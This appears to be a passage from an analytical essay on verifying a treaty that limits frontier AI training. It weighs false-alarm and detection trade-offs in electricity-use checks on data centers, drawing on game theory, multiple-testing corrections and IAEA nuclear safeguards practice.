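Game theory explains why some of the harm from false alarms may be unavoidable. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members have agreed to hold back production. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals produce, and the price drops if a firm cheats or if demand is weak. In the model, the firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a set level, and they go back to cooperating after a fixed time. Weak demand therefore sets off price wars even though no firm cheats.

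The same reasoning applies to a treaty if four premises hold. First, no court can force a state to comply, so a state complies only if it would lose more than it gained by cheating. Second, states see each other's conduct only through noisy evidence. Third, they have to base punishment on that evidence. Fourth, complying states sometimes produce bad evidence. States will therefore sometimes punish partners that comply. They can't excuse a partner for seeming honest, because a cheater would seem honest too.

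How much do compliers lose? Let g be what a state gains from one week of cheating and L what it loses if punished. Cheating raises its chance of punishment from α to d, so it doesn't pay as long as (d − α) × L is at least g. The smallest punishment that deters is therefore

L = g / (d − α)

and it costs a complying state α × L a week on average. With the figures for the electricity check, and every alarm leading straight to punishment, this gives:

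| Alarm threshold | Punishment needed | Average weekly cost to a complying state |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MWh | 1.2 × g | 0.028 × g |
| 300 MWh | 2.0 × g | 0.0027 × g |
| 400 MWh | 6.3 × g | 0.0002 × g |

Rare, heavy punishment based on strong evidence harms compliant governments less than frequent, light punishment based on weak evidence, because strong evidence distinguishes them from cheaters much better.

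Stricter treaties usually leave more to gain by cheating, so they need harsher punishments to deter it. Downs and colleagues give an example in which two countries agree to cut tariffs from 100%. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut. The largest cut that any punishment can sustain is about 37%, and it requires the threat of ending cooperation forever. Their example has no noise, but if it did, a single false alarm could destroy the treaty with the largest cut.

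Suppose that false alarms have a 5% chance of ending a treaty each year. The treaty's chance of surviving n years is then 0.95^n, which is 60% after ten years and 50% after 13.5. Those are poor odds for an agreement that every party is keeping. For the treaty to have a 95% chance of surviving its first ten years, the yearly probability would have to be about 0.5%.

### Milder punishment, delay and consultation

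One way to limit the harm from false alarms is to punish less. If a false alarm suspended the treaty for six months instead of ending it, and this happened once per 20 years of operation, the treaty would be suspended about 2.4% of the time. But a lighter penalty deters less, so the parties would have to apply it on weaker evidence to get the same effect. *Green Porter model and APS1986* (yyasuda, 2010) quotes David Pearce making this point about cartels. He says that milder punishment over a wider range of signals is generally less efficient, because the wider range does not distinguish good behavior from bad as well.

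Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012) reports a long series of games in which players contributed to a common fund and could pay to punish one another. When players had accurate information, harsher punishment steadily raised net earnings. When the information was noisy, groups were worse off with ordinary punishment than with none, and severe punishment left them about as well off as no punishment. Students playing for money are very different from governments, but the result is a reason to doubt that some enforcement is always better than none.

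Heavy punishment still has practical drawbacks. It also hurts the government imposing it, which may not follow through. The last row of the table depends on the bell curve being accurate four standard deviations out, where inspectors have the least data. If the true false-alarm rate there were 0.1% instead of 0.003%, compliant governments would suffer the heaviest penalty about 30 times as often as planned.

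Delay works better in theory. A few more weeks of data help to distinguish a cheating state from a complying one, because continued cheating keeps producing suspicious evidence, while chance anomalies usually pass. But the cheating state also keeps gaining during those weeks. For AI, waiting could defeat the purpose of verification. Daley points out that a regime that detects a forbidden training run only after somebody has finished and copied the model provides information rather than a warning. Delay suits violations that build up slowly, such as a gradual diversion of chips.

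Consultation reduces the noise itself, and it matters more for treaties than for cartels. Every firm in Green and Porter's model sees the same price, so all of them know when a price war is due. But states often rely on private intelligence. If one state penalizes another based on evidence the other hasn't seen, the other may mistake the penalty for aggression. Park's *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (2009) analyzes this problem in trade disputes, where the World Trade Organization can give an impartial third-party opinion. Governments have also handled suspicions privately. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describe a "gentlemen's agreement" under which Washington and Moscow avoided public criticism over possible breaches of the 1963 treaty.

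In one of O'Neill's examples, a better test leads the observer to accuse more cautiously. The probability of a false accusation falls from 24% to 10%, while the probability of accusing a real violator barely changes, from 46.7% to 46.2%. The inspected state responds to this caution by cheating slightly more, 14.3% of the time instead of 12.5%, but both sides are still better off. O'Neill also gives the example of drilling for radioactivity after a suspicious tremor, a follow-up that brings false alarms close to zero but misses some explosions.

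Downs and colleagues doubt that talking is enough where the temptation to cheat is strong. They argue that treaties with high compliance and little enforcement mostly require small changes from states, so their record provides little evidence about demanding treaties. They cite the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, an ambitious agreement that Japan broke systematically and often in secret. A limit on frontier AI would presumably be demanding too. The two views are reasonably compatible if consultation comes first and penalties remain available for cases it doesn't resolve.

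### Does a published allowance give cheaters cover?

Iklé's worry applies to any allowance for false alarms. If the parties announce that they expect some alarms to be false, a cheater can claim that the alarm it triggered is one of them.

Suppose the members of the example agreement publish an allowance of 20 false alarms a year. Anyone who knows the spread of the errors can work out that the threshold must be about 336 MWh. Knowing this helps little if an operator hides a 300 MWh job, because the chance of an alarm is 36% each week and 99% over ten weeks. An operator who hides only 100 MWh faces a chance of 0.9% a week, or 38% over a full year. The objection is therefore partly valid for small violations that continue for a long time. Secrecy would not remove the problem, since operators could learn roughly where the threshold lay from the readings that led to inquiries.

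Publishing the expected number of false alarms also makes it easier to notice when a country has too many alarms. A country with 100 of the 1,000 sites should have about two false alarms a year. If errors are independent, it would have eight or more by chance only about once in 900 years. Without an agreed number, its government could dismiss eight alarms as normal, and that would be hard to disprove.

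How easily an allowance can be abused depends on what it permits. The 1974 understanding excused breaches, so a state could in principle have planned two a year and called both accidents. As safeguards, the United States was to review every breach and never name a safe size. An allowance used only to set the alarm threshold is harder to abuse, because every alarm still leads to an inquiry, including those within the expected 20.

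### Who picks the number

Daley attributes the dispute over three or seven inspections to different political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Daley also cites the historian Nancy Gallagher for the view that monitoring capability alone never settles what counts as adequate verification. Foster's remarks to Fedorenko support this, as does *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which scores the strength of verification in 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but with large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored 19, below the 36 for the Open Skies treaty on observation flights. Wan and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explains such cases better than the danger of the weapons does. They chose the weights in the score themselves, so the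 exact figures are less reliable than the pattern.

A government may choose 4 false alarms a year or 610, but the current electricity check can't combine 4 false alarms with a 77% chance of detection. Someone who demands both is either asking for better evidence, which usually means more intrusive inspection, or trying to defeat the treaty. Daley expects opponents of an AI agreement to present such demands as engineering requirements. That tactic would be easier to spot if governments agreed early on a number of false alarms and the detection probability that goes with it.

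The example agreement therefore needs two limits on false alarms. The values used from here on are assumed for illustration. The members accept an average of 20 false inquiries a year across all 1,000 sites, and a 5% chance of at least one false formal accusation over the ten years.

With 52,000 checks a year, the first allowance permits a false-alarm rate of one in 2,600 per check. Twenty inquiries of five working days each would take less than half of one inspector's year, so the limit protects the operators' secrets and the governments' patience more than the inspectorate's budget. The second allowance is far stricter. If every alarm led directly to an accusation, α would have to be about one in ten million, and the electricity check would miss nearly every hidden job of 300 MWh in any given week. Inquiries therefore have to clear almost all false alarms before they lead to accusations.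 Over ten years there would be about 200 false alarms, and to stay within 5%, no more than about one in 4,000 inquiries at complying sites could end in an accusation.

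## Controlling the chance of any false alarm

The example agreement limits the expected number of false inquiries to 20 a year. It also limits the probability of at least one false accusation in ten years to 5%. The second limit is on a family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false alarm in a family of checks. A family is the set of checks over which the parties count errors.

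If one fault causes errors at many sites at once, as in the earlier energy-formula example, the expected number of false alarms is the same as with independent errors, but the family-wise error rate is much lower.

The family-wise rate is the chance of at least one false alarm, so a decade with one counts the same as a decade with a hundred. That is reasonable for accusations, because a single false one may wreck the treaty. It isn't useful for inquiries. With 20 false inquiries expected each year, at least one is practically certain, and a rate of almost 100% doesn't show governments how large the burden will be.

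### Bonferroni, Šidák and Holm

Write F for the family-wise error rate that the parties will accept and N for the number of checks in the family. The simplest way to stay within F is to run each check at α = F/N. This is the Bonferroni correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, and the proof takes two lines:

P(at least one false alarm) ≤ P(false alarm on check 1) + … + P(false alarm on check N)

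≤ N × F/N = F

The first line holds because the sum on the right counts every outcome with a false alarm at least once, and counts outcomes with several false alarms once for each false alarm. It holds even if the checks don't err independently. It also holds if some parties are cheating, since checks on them can't produce false alarms and the sum then has fewer terms.

If the checks do err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is exactly 1 − (1 − α)^N. Setting this equal to F and solving for α gives the version published by the statistician Zbyněk Šidák in 1967:

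α = 1 − (1 − F)^(1/N)

This is slightly more lenient than F/N. It is also safe under the common kinds of positive dependence, in which checks tend to err together. Under negative dependence, when an error on one check makes an error on another less likely, the true rate can slightly exceed F. With F at 5%, the sum in Bonferroni's proof shows that the true rate can't exceed 5.13%, however many checks there are.

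Sture Holm's procedure gains more in some cases. Inspectors sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the smallest with F/N, the next with F/(N − 1), the next with F/(N − 2), and so on. They raise an alarm for each p-value until one exceeds its limit, then stop.

Suppose inspectors run five kinds of check on one site and accept a 5% chance of any false alarm. If they ran each check at 5%, the chance would be 23% with independent errors. The p-values below are invented to show where the methods differ:

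| p-value | No correction (limit 0.05) | Bonferroni (limit 0.01) | Šidák (limit 0.0102) | Holm (limit in brackets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0040 | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm (0.0100) |
| 0.0101 | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm (0.0125) |
| 0.0150 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm (0.0167) |
| 0.0400 | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm (0.0250) |
| 0.3000 | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm (not reached) |

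Holm's procedure raises three alarms where Bonferroni's raises one, yet it gives the same guarantee under any dependence. To see why, suppose the parties are complying on m of the N checks. Inspectors going down the sorted list reach the first of these m checks after at most N − m others, so its limit is at most F/m. A false alarm therefore requires at least one of the m checks to have a p-value of F/m or less. By Bonferroni's bound, the probability of that is at most m × F/m = F.

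Holm's procedure suits several checks on one site better than one check on many sites, because its advantage almost disappears when nearly everyone complies. If ten of 1,000 sites were cheating and all ten raised alarms, the limit for the next site would rise only from F/1,000 to F/990. Countries could also object on diplomatic grounds, since a reading in one country could become an alarm merely because inspectors had caught another country cheating.

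### What strict thresholds cost in detection

If every alarm in the example agreement led straight to an accusation, the family would be all 520,000 checks. Limiting the chance of any false alarm to 5% would then require an α of about 9.6 × 10^-8. On a bell curve, that puts the threshold about 5.2 standard deviations above zero. For the electricity check, the threshold would be 521 MWh, compared with 309 MWh at α = 0.001. Using Šidák's formula would lower the 521 MWh threshold by only half a megawatt-hour.

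A hidden job that uses 500 MWh in a week shifts the curve by 5 standard deviations. The strict check would catch it 42% of the time in any one week, compared with 97% at α = 0.001. It would catch the smaller job of 300 MWh 1.4% of the time, compared with 46% at α = 0.001.

The threshold rises slowly as α falls. Here it rose by about two-thirds when α fell by a factor of about 10,000, so the loss of detection is mostly among medium-sized violations. A hidden job would have to use 437 MWh to have a 90% chance of being detected in a single week at α = 0.001, and 649 MWh at the strict threshold. If the weekly errors were independent, the strict check would have a 99.6% chance of catching the 500 MWh job within ten weeks. For the 300 MWh job, the chance would be 13% after ten weeks and 51% after a year.

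More accurate evidence can recover most of the loss. Halving the standard deviation to 50 MWh would lower the strict threshold to 260 MWh and raise the weekly chance of catching the 300 MWh job from 1.4% to 79%. Mullen and Reardon (1981), in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, reached a similar conclusion about plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel. They varied seven factors, including the false-alarm probability, in a computer model of inspections. The three that most affected detection were the accuracy of the inspectors' measurements, the amount of material they had to detect and the plant's throughput.

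### The case against correcting

Some statisticians think that correcting for multiple comparisons reduces detection too much. In 1990, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that researchers who make many comparisons need not correct for them. According to *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data*, one argument is that corrections rest on a "universal null hypothesis" in which chance explains the findings, whereas science assumes that nature follows laws that people can discover. The other argument is that corrections cause researchers to miss real effects.

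The first argument is weaker for treaties than for epidemiology, because the universal null hypothesis for a treaty is that every party is complying everywhere, which governments hope is true and which may be nearly true. The second argument applies fully to treaties, as the electricity check shows.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, say that making no formal correction is likely to mislead in large exploratory searches, where intuition can't keep track of the errors. But they consider Bonferroni's method justified only if real effects are very unlikely beforehand and false positives are so much worse than misses that everyone affected would accept a detection probability of a few percent. They prefer multilevel models, which estimate many related quantities together and use information about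 each to estimate the others. With such a model, inspectors might use readings from similar data centers to judge whether one site's reading is unusual.

Under their conditions, inspectors in the example agreement fairly clearly shouldn't apply a family-wise correction to alarms that merely open inquiries, because a needless inquiry does far less harm than a missed violation might. A false accusation comes much closer to meeting the conditions, although governments that fear cheating would still object to a detection probability of 1.4%. Those governments could reasonably accept a strict standard for accusations if inspectors used a more sensitive check to decide where to look first.

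Medical researchers have argued over the same question in trials that compare several treatments with one control group. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* describes the view that different treatments raise separate questions and need no joint correction, since nobody would correct for them if each were tested in its own trial. One refinement is to correct when the treatments are different doses of the same drug but not when they are different drugs. By this reasoning, the sites of one country resemble doses of one drug, because an alarm at any of them casts doubt on the same government, while different countries resemble different drugs. The counterargument is that researchers usually report all the treatments in one paper and compare them with each other, as a treaty's governing body would report on and compare countries.

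Researchers also differ in whether they correct for multiple tests. *Prevalence of Multiplicity and Appropriate Adjustments Among Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trials* examined 300 trials and found that only 85 made the correction in all their primary analyses.

### Which checks belong in the family

In *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*, Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for when to correct for multiple testing and which tests to include. Under this rule, researchers should correct if and only if they emphasize some results more than others because those results have small p-values. The correction should cover the whole family of tests from which they picked those results. In the paper's example, a company tests three doses of a drug, finds that only one works, and avoids a correction by claiming that it asked three separate questions. The rule requires the company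 to correct for all three tests because it singled out one dose based on its result.

Inspectors who report only their alarms are also selecting results by p-value. If the governing body hears about alarms from any country but not about the other checks, the family of tests is every check made under the agreement. The same rule applies to a government that examines 500 foreign sites with its own satellites and presents only the most suspicious reading. Other governments need to know about the remaining 499 to judge that reading.

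The choice of family can matter more than the choice of F. In each row below, the family-wise error rate is 5%, and the inspectors divide it equally by Bonferroni's method:

| Family | Checks in the family | Alarm threshold | Weekly chance of detecting a 500 MWh job | Expected false alarms in the whole agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site, one year | 52 | 310 MWh | 97% | 500 |
| One site, ten years | 520 | 373 MWh | 90% | 50 |
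| 100 sites, ten years | 52,000 | 476 MWh | 59% | 0.5 |
| All sites, ten years | 520,000 | 521 MWh | 42% | 0.05 |

An agency could truthfully claim "a 5% false-alarm rate" under any of these definitions, though the expected number of false alarms varies by a factor of 10,000 among them. Negotiators will therefore argue for small families if they want sensitive checks and for large ones if they fear false charges.

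For accusations, it is reasonable to treat each country's tests as one family, because governments accuse other governments, not individual sites. Each country would then know its own risk of a false accusation, but the chance of at least one across the treaty would still grow with the number of countries. Suppose ten countries have 100 sites each, and each country has a 5% chance of being falsely accused over ten years. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one country is falsely accused is about 40%. A member might accept that if its concern were its own reputation, but probably not if it were worried about the treaty's survival. This is why the 5% limit in the example agreement covers all countries together.

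### Large countries, small countries and negotiated shares

The parties also have to decide how to divide the permitted errors. Suppose the example agreement has 20 members. One has 400 sites, another has 10, and the other 18 share the remaining 590 equally. The members accept 20 false inquiries a year in total, and they could divide them equally among sites or equally among countries:

| | Country with 400 sites | Country with 10 sites |
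|---|---|---|
| Equal rate per site: false inquiries a year | 8 | 0.2 |
| Equal rate per site: weekly chance of detecting a 300 MWh job at one site | 36% | 36% |
| Equal rate per country: false inquiries a year | 1 | 1 |
| Equal rate per country: weekly chance of detecting a 300 MWh job at one site | 18% | 54% |

With equal false-alarm rates per site, the large country receives eight false inquiries a year, while the small one receives one every five years. The large country's government may conclude that the inspectors are biased, although they treat every building alike. Equal rates per country remove that grievance but raise the threshold in the large country to 390 MWh and lower it in the small one to 289 MWh. Checks are then least sensitive in the country with the most computing power and the most places to hide a job. For an AI agreement, that seems worse than the appearance of bias.

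The weighted Bonferroni method allows anything in between. The parties give each check a weight w, with all the weights adding up to 1, and run that check at

α = w × F

The proof is the same as before, since the separate rates still add up to F. Expected numbers of false alarms also add up, so the same weights can divide the 20 false inquiries. For example, the parties could make each country's share proportional to the square root of its number of sites. The large country would then have about three false inquiries a year and a 27% weekly chance of detection per site, while the small one would have one false inquiry every two years and a 46% chance.

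Weights can also be based on each site's risk. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 sites are large enough for a forbidden training run and that the parties assign them half of the 20 false inquiries. The weekly chance of catching a 300 MWh job rises from 36% to 63% at those sites and falls from 36% to 30% at the other 950. This is a good trade because the threshold depends only weakly on α. The large sites' false-alarm rate rises tenfold, but the other sites' rate falls by less than half, which raises their threshold by less than 20 MWh. The operators of the large sites would have to accept about ten false inquiries a year in total, or one per site every five years.

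Diplomats can negotiate over specific weights. A country that wants fewer false inquiries has to say which others should have more, or accept less detection on its own territory. The parties must fix the weights before they see the readings. Otherwise, someone could move a share of the allowed false-alarm rate to a suspicious site and turn its reading into an alarm. Dividing the rate among future years is harder, because nobody knows how many checks there will be.

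### Dividing a rate within one inspection

Nuclear inspectors have divided false-alarm rates among tests for decades. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, assume an agreed total rate and study how to split it between two tests on the same plant. One test uses the material unaccounted for (MUF), the gap between the plant's books and its measured stock. The other uses the difference statistic (D). To calculate it, inspectors remeasure a random sample of items and scale up the average difference from the operator's results to the whole stock. If an operator takes material, the MUF test may find the gap, and if the operator falsifies figures to close that gap, the D test may detect the falsification.

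What Avenhaus and Nakicenovic call the false-alarm equation states that, if nobody has diverted anything,

1 − F = P(neither test raises an alarm)

If the tests are independent, the right-hand side is (1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂), which is Šidák's formula generalized to allow different rates. If they are perfectly positively correlated, the total F equals the larger of the two rates. If they are perfectly negatively correlated, F equals their sum, which is Bonferroni's upper limit. With both tests at 2.5%, the total is 4.9% for independent tests, 2.5% for perfect positive correlation and 5% for perfect negative correlation.

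MUF and D are negatively correlated because both use the operator's measurements. If the operator's instrument reads the plant's output too high, less material seems to be missing, but the operator's figures exceed the inspectors' by more. With a negative correlation, the total chance of a false alarm can vary only between 4.9% and 5%, so Avenhaus and Nakicenovic conclude that inspectors can ignore the correlation in practice. A strong positive correlation would make the correction stricter than necessary. This could easily happen with AI checks if a busy week increased both electricity use and network traffic.

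They studied a reprocessing plant near Buffalo, New York, and found that roughly equal rates gave the best protection against an operator who chose the best way to divert 10 kg of plutonium. However, splitting the 5% false-alarm rate makes the MUF test less likely to detect a diversion. The standard deviation of MUF over six months was 4.1 kg, so if the operator took all 10 kg without falsifying anything, the test would have a 78% chance of detecting it with the whole 5% rate and a 68% chance with half.

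Unequal shares of the false-alarm probability are sometimes better. In its manual on safeguards statistics, the IAEA (1982) works through an example of a uranium fuel plant where the correlation between the two tests is −0.57. It uses a graph to find the best shares of a 5% total, reading off 3.5% for D and 2.1% for MUF. These add up to 5.6%, and because negatively correlated tests rarely give false alarms together, the true total is at least 5.5%. The graph was evidently a little too coarse to meet the 5% target accurately. The unequal shares made only a modest difference. For a diversion of 1,500 kg of uranium, the highest chance of a miss among the strategies in the manual's table was 9.5%, compared with 10.3% for equal shares.

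The manual also describes a single test that combines the evidence, and it worked better. It uses MUF minus D, which corrects the gap in the books for the bias that the inspectors' own measurements reveal. With the whole 5% false alarm rate, the test's highest chance of a miss was 7%. Separate tests have a practical advantage, according to Avenhaus and Nakicenovic, because inspectors can tell immediately from the one that raised the alarm where the trouble probably lies. A sensible compromise might be to use the combined test to decide whether to raise an alarm and the separate ones to investigate it.

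The manual includes only a plant's "principal" tests in the controlled false-alarm rate. Inspectors may also run many supplemental tests, for example to see whether errors look random or to find the cause of an alarm. The IAEA expects a few of these to give positive results by chance and advises inspectors not to worry unduly about them. This agrees with the rule Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, as long as inspectors don't later pick out a supplemental result as evidence of cheating.

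### Many items and one total

Inspectors also test items one at a time. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the IAEA's rule that an item counts as defective if its measured content differs from the declared value by more than three standard deviations in the suspicious direction. A correctly declared item fails this test 0.135% of the time. In one synthetic example of an enrichment plant, inspectors make 137 measurements. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 17%. Raising the threshold to about 3.4 standard deviations would reduce that chance to 5%.

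Item tests are weak against an operator who takes a little material from everywhere. Bevill and colleagues calculate the probability of detection across several groups of items as one minus the product of each group's probability of a miss, then look for the diverter's best plan. In their example, the diverter takes about a fifth of the target amount from the depleted uranium and the rest from the enriched uranium. The chance of detection is 2.6% in one group and 8.8% in the other, or 11.2% overall.

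An overall difference statistic is better suited to this kind of violation because many small discrepancies in the same direction add up, while random errors partly cancel. In *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2019) compared item tests alone, the difference statistic alone, and both together. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, Krieger, Bevill and colleagues (2023) studied whether combining the two would let inspectors measure fewer items.

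The detection rates of two tests can be compared fairly only when their false-alarm rates are equal. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards*, give an example in which an operator falsifies 40 of 200 items and inspectors check 30. The difference statistic detects the falsification 14% of the time, and the item tests detect it 6% of the time. But they describe the threshold for the difference statistic in this example as one standard deviation, which an honest operator would exceed about 16% of the time, so its higher detection rate is not evidence that it is the better test.

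Inspectors could divide the false-alarm allowance in the example agreement in the same way. For a country with 100 sites, the current allowance permits two false inquiries a year, or a 3.8% chance of one in any week. They could assign all of that chance to separate site checks, or half to the site checks and half to one check of the country's total electricity use. If errors at the sites were independent, the total would have a standard deviation of 1,000 MWh.

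| | Site checks only | Half on the sites, half on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Site threshold | 336 MWh | 355 MWh |
| Weekly chance that the site check catches a 300 MWh job at one site | 36% | 29% |
| Weekly chance of catching 30 MWh hidden at each of 100 sites | 10% | At least 82% |

The check on the total lowers the site checks' chance of detection by seven percentage points but closes a large gap in detection. However, it depends on the sites' errors being independent because, as Burr and colleagues point out, more measurements can't reduce an error that all of them share. Suppose the error at each site still had a standard deviation of 100 MWh, but part of it was common to all the sites, such as the error from a fault in the energy formula, and that part had a standard deviation of 30 MWh. The standard deviation of the country's total would then be about 3,150 MWh instead of 1,000, and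 the chance of catching the same violation with the check on the total would fall from 82% to 13%. Inspectors would need to measure how much of the error the sites shared before giving half of the allowance to this check.

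## Controlling the share of alarms that are false

A list with one false alarm among 50 real ones fails the family-wise standard, but it would be very useful to inspectors choosing which sites to look into. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the share of alarms that are false. If a family of checks raises R alarms and V of them are false, that share is V/R. The false discovery rate is its expected value, with the share counted as zero when there are no alarms.

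### The procedure on ten sites

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure starts with a chosen limit q on the false discovery rate. Inspectors sort the N p-values from smallest to largest and give the one at rank i a threshold of i × q/N. They find the largest p-value that is within its threshold, then raise an alarm for its check and for every check with a smaller p-value.

The ten p-values below are invented. Both methods use 5%, as q in one case and as the family-wise error rate in the other.

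| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Benjamini-Hochberg result | Bonferroni result (limit 0.005) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 2 | 0.0041 | 0.010 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 3 | 0.0120 | 0.015 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 4 | 0.0230 | 0.020 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 5 | 0.0240 | 0.025 | Alarm | No alarm |
| 6 | 0.0310 | 0.030 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 7 | 0.2000 | 0.035 | No alarm | No alarm |
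| 8 | 0.3500 | 0.040 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 9 | 0.6000 | 0.045 | No alarm | No alarm |
| 10 | 0.9000 | 0.050 | No alarm | No alarm |

The site at rank 4 exceeds its own limit but still gets an alarm, because the site at rank 5 is within its limit. If inspectors raised an alarm for every p-value up to 0.024, ten complying sites would produce 0.24 false alarms on average. There are five alarms at that cutoff, so a cautious estimate of the false share is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. A cutoff of 0.031 would raise the estimate to 0.31/6, or 5.2%. The procedure uses the largest cutoff that keeps this estimate within q.

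The true rate also stays within q if the errors are independent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, give a proof that comes down to one cancellation. Take one complying site and hold all the other readings fixed. Those readings determine the total number of alarms, k, that there would be if this site raised one. The site raises an alarm only if its p-value is at most kq/N, which happens with probability kq/N, and its alarm then makes up 1/k of the total. It therefore adds

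(kq/N) × (1/k) = q/N

to the false discovery rate, whatever k is. If N₀ of the N sites comply, the rate is exactly q × N₀/N.

### When every party complies

If every party complies, any alarm is false. The share V/R is then 1 when there is at least one alarm and 0 when there are none. The average of a quantity that can only be 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1, so

false discovery rate = P(at least one false alarm) = family-wise error rate

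This holds for any procedure and any dependence between the checks. Benjamini (2010), in *Discovering the false discovery rate*, recalls that he and Hochberg chose their definition partly for this property, which they considered essential for medical research. Averaging the false share only over occasions with at least one alarm would always give 100% under full compliance, and no procedure could reduce it.

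So the method allows more alarms than a family-wise method only when there are real violations to find. Suppose the example agreement applied it each week to all 1,000 sites, with q at 10%. The table compares it with Bonferroni's method at the same 10%, which sets the electricity check's threshold at 372 MWh. The table assumes that errors are independent and that every violating site hides a 300 MWh job. Statisticians have other versions of the method for checks that arrive in sequence.

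| Violations | Typical Benjamini-Hochberg threshold | Violating sites detected: Benjamini-Hochberg | Violating sites detected: Bonferroni | False alarms a week: Benjamini-Hochberg | False alarms a week: Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 372 MWh | – | – | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| 20 sites | 308 MWh | 47% | 24% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| All 100 sites of one country | 241 MWh | 72% | 24% | 7 | 0.1 |

With no violators, the two methods give almost the same results. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure has a 10% chance of raising any alarm in a given week, compared with 9.5% for Bonferroni's. Benjamini-Hochberg raises slightly more false alarms because one false alarm loosens the limit for the next. Finner and Roters (2002), in *Multiple hypotheses testing and expected number of type I. errors*, derive formulas for the expected number of false alarms under full compliance. For many independent checks, this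 number is close to q/(1 − q)².

With 20 violators, the procedure catches twice as many as Bonferroni's method. It also raises about one false alarm for every eight real ones, which most inspectorates would readily accept. The chance of at least one false alarm in the week rises above 60%, although the false discovery rate is still just under 10%.

The third case is harder to accept. The violating country's 72 or so real alarms loosen the threshold for everyone, and all seven false alarms occur in complying countries. If the violation lasted a year, those countries would face more than 350 false inquiries, although the allowance is 20. A country with ten sites would have about four false alarms a year, compared with one every 16 years when everybody complies. The false discovery rate would still be within its limit, at 9%.

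The procedure is no better than a fixed threshold at catching a lone violator. Suppose the members raised q to 23%, which under full compliance would use up the allowance of 20 false inquiries a year. The procedure would then catch a single hidden 300 MWh job 34% of the time, while the fixed threshold of 336 MWh, which uses the same allowance, would catch it 36% of the time. For a treaty that most parties keep, the procedure is therefore useful mainly as insurance against widespread cheating.

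### Sites that err together

The proof above assumes independent errors, which data centers with the same weather and energy formula won't have. Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the guarantee also holds under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, a higher reading at a complying site must never make high readings elsewhere less likely. With bell-curve errors, this holds if no complying site's error is negatively correlated with any other site's. Errors from a heat wave that raises electricity use everywhere meet this condition. But errors from a check that compares each site with the average of all sites don't, because one high reading raises the average and makes the other sites look lower.

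For any other dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

For 1,000 sites the sum is about 7.5, so a limit of 10% becomes 1.3%. The threshold for a lone alarm rises from 372 to 420 MWh, and the weekly chance of catching a lone 300 MWh job falls from 25% to 12%. The detection rate falls from 47% to about 20% with 20 violators, and from 72% to 39% with 100. Bonferroni's method also works under any dependence, and its detection rate is 24% in all three cases. The corrected procedure has looser limits than Bonferroni's only when the week has at least eight alarms.

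Benjamini and Yekutieli call their correction "very often unneeded". Benjamini later cited simulation evidence that two-sided tests with normally distributed errors don't need it, whatever their correlations, although this had not been completely proved. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, lists another option that works under any dependence, a version of the procedure that uses e-values, a different measure of evidence, instead of p-values.

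Positive dependence can produce many false alarms at once even when the guarantee holds. In *What FDR control doesn't do*, the blogger ekernf01 runs the procedure on 1,000 identical p-values with q at 10%. It selects nothing 90% of the time and all 1,000 the other 10%. In the example agreement, a shared fault of this kind would put every complying site under inquiry one week in ten, for an average of 100 false alarms a week instead of 0.12. A fixed false-alarm rate of 0.0001 would average 0.1 a week whether or not the errors were linked. Members who have agreed on a yearly number of false inquiries would therefore need a separate cap, because limiting the false discovery rate doesn't limit that number.

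### Why an average share doesn't protect one country

A 10% false discovery rate means that the share of alarms that are false averages 10% over many uses of the procedure, including those that raise no alarm. An official might misread it as a 90% chance that any particular alarm is real. The rate doesn't even apply to a single list of alarms as a whole. In a comment printed with Benjamini's article, the statistician Ernst Wit pointed out that rejecting r hypotheses at level α doesn't mean that αr of them are wrong, even on average.

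Suppose one of the 1,000 sites is hiding a 300 MWh job. With q at 10%, about two-thirds of weeks have no alarms, and these count as having a false share of zero. In weeks with alarms, the average false share is about 31%. If every site complies, all alarms are false, so that average is 100%. Governments only discuss alarms in weeks that have them, so they would always face the higher average for those weeks.

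The risk that an alarm is false varies even more between countries. If one country cheats at all 100 of its sites and no other country cheats, every alarm in that country is real and every alarm elsewhere is false, so the 9% average describes neither group. A government defending itself could rightly reply that the share of false alarms in the whole list is no evidence about its own sites.

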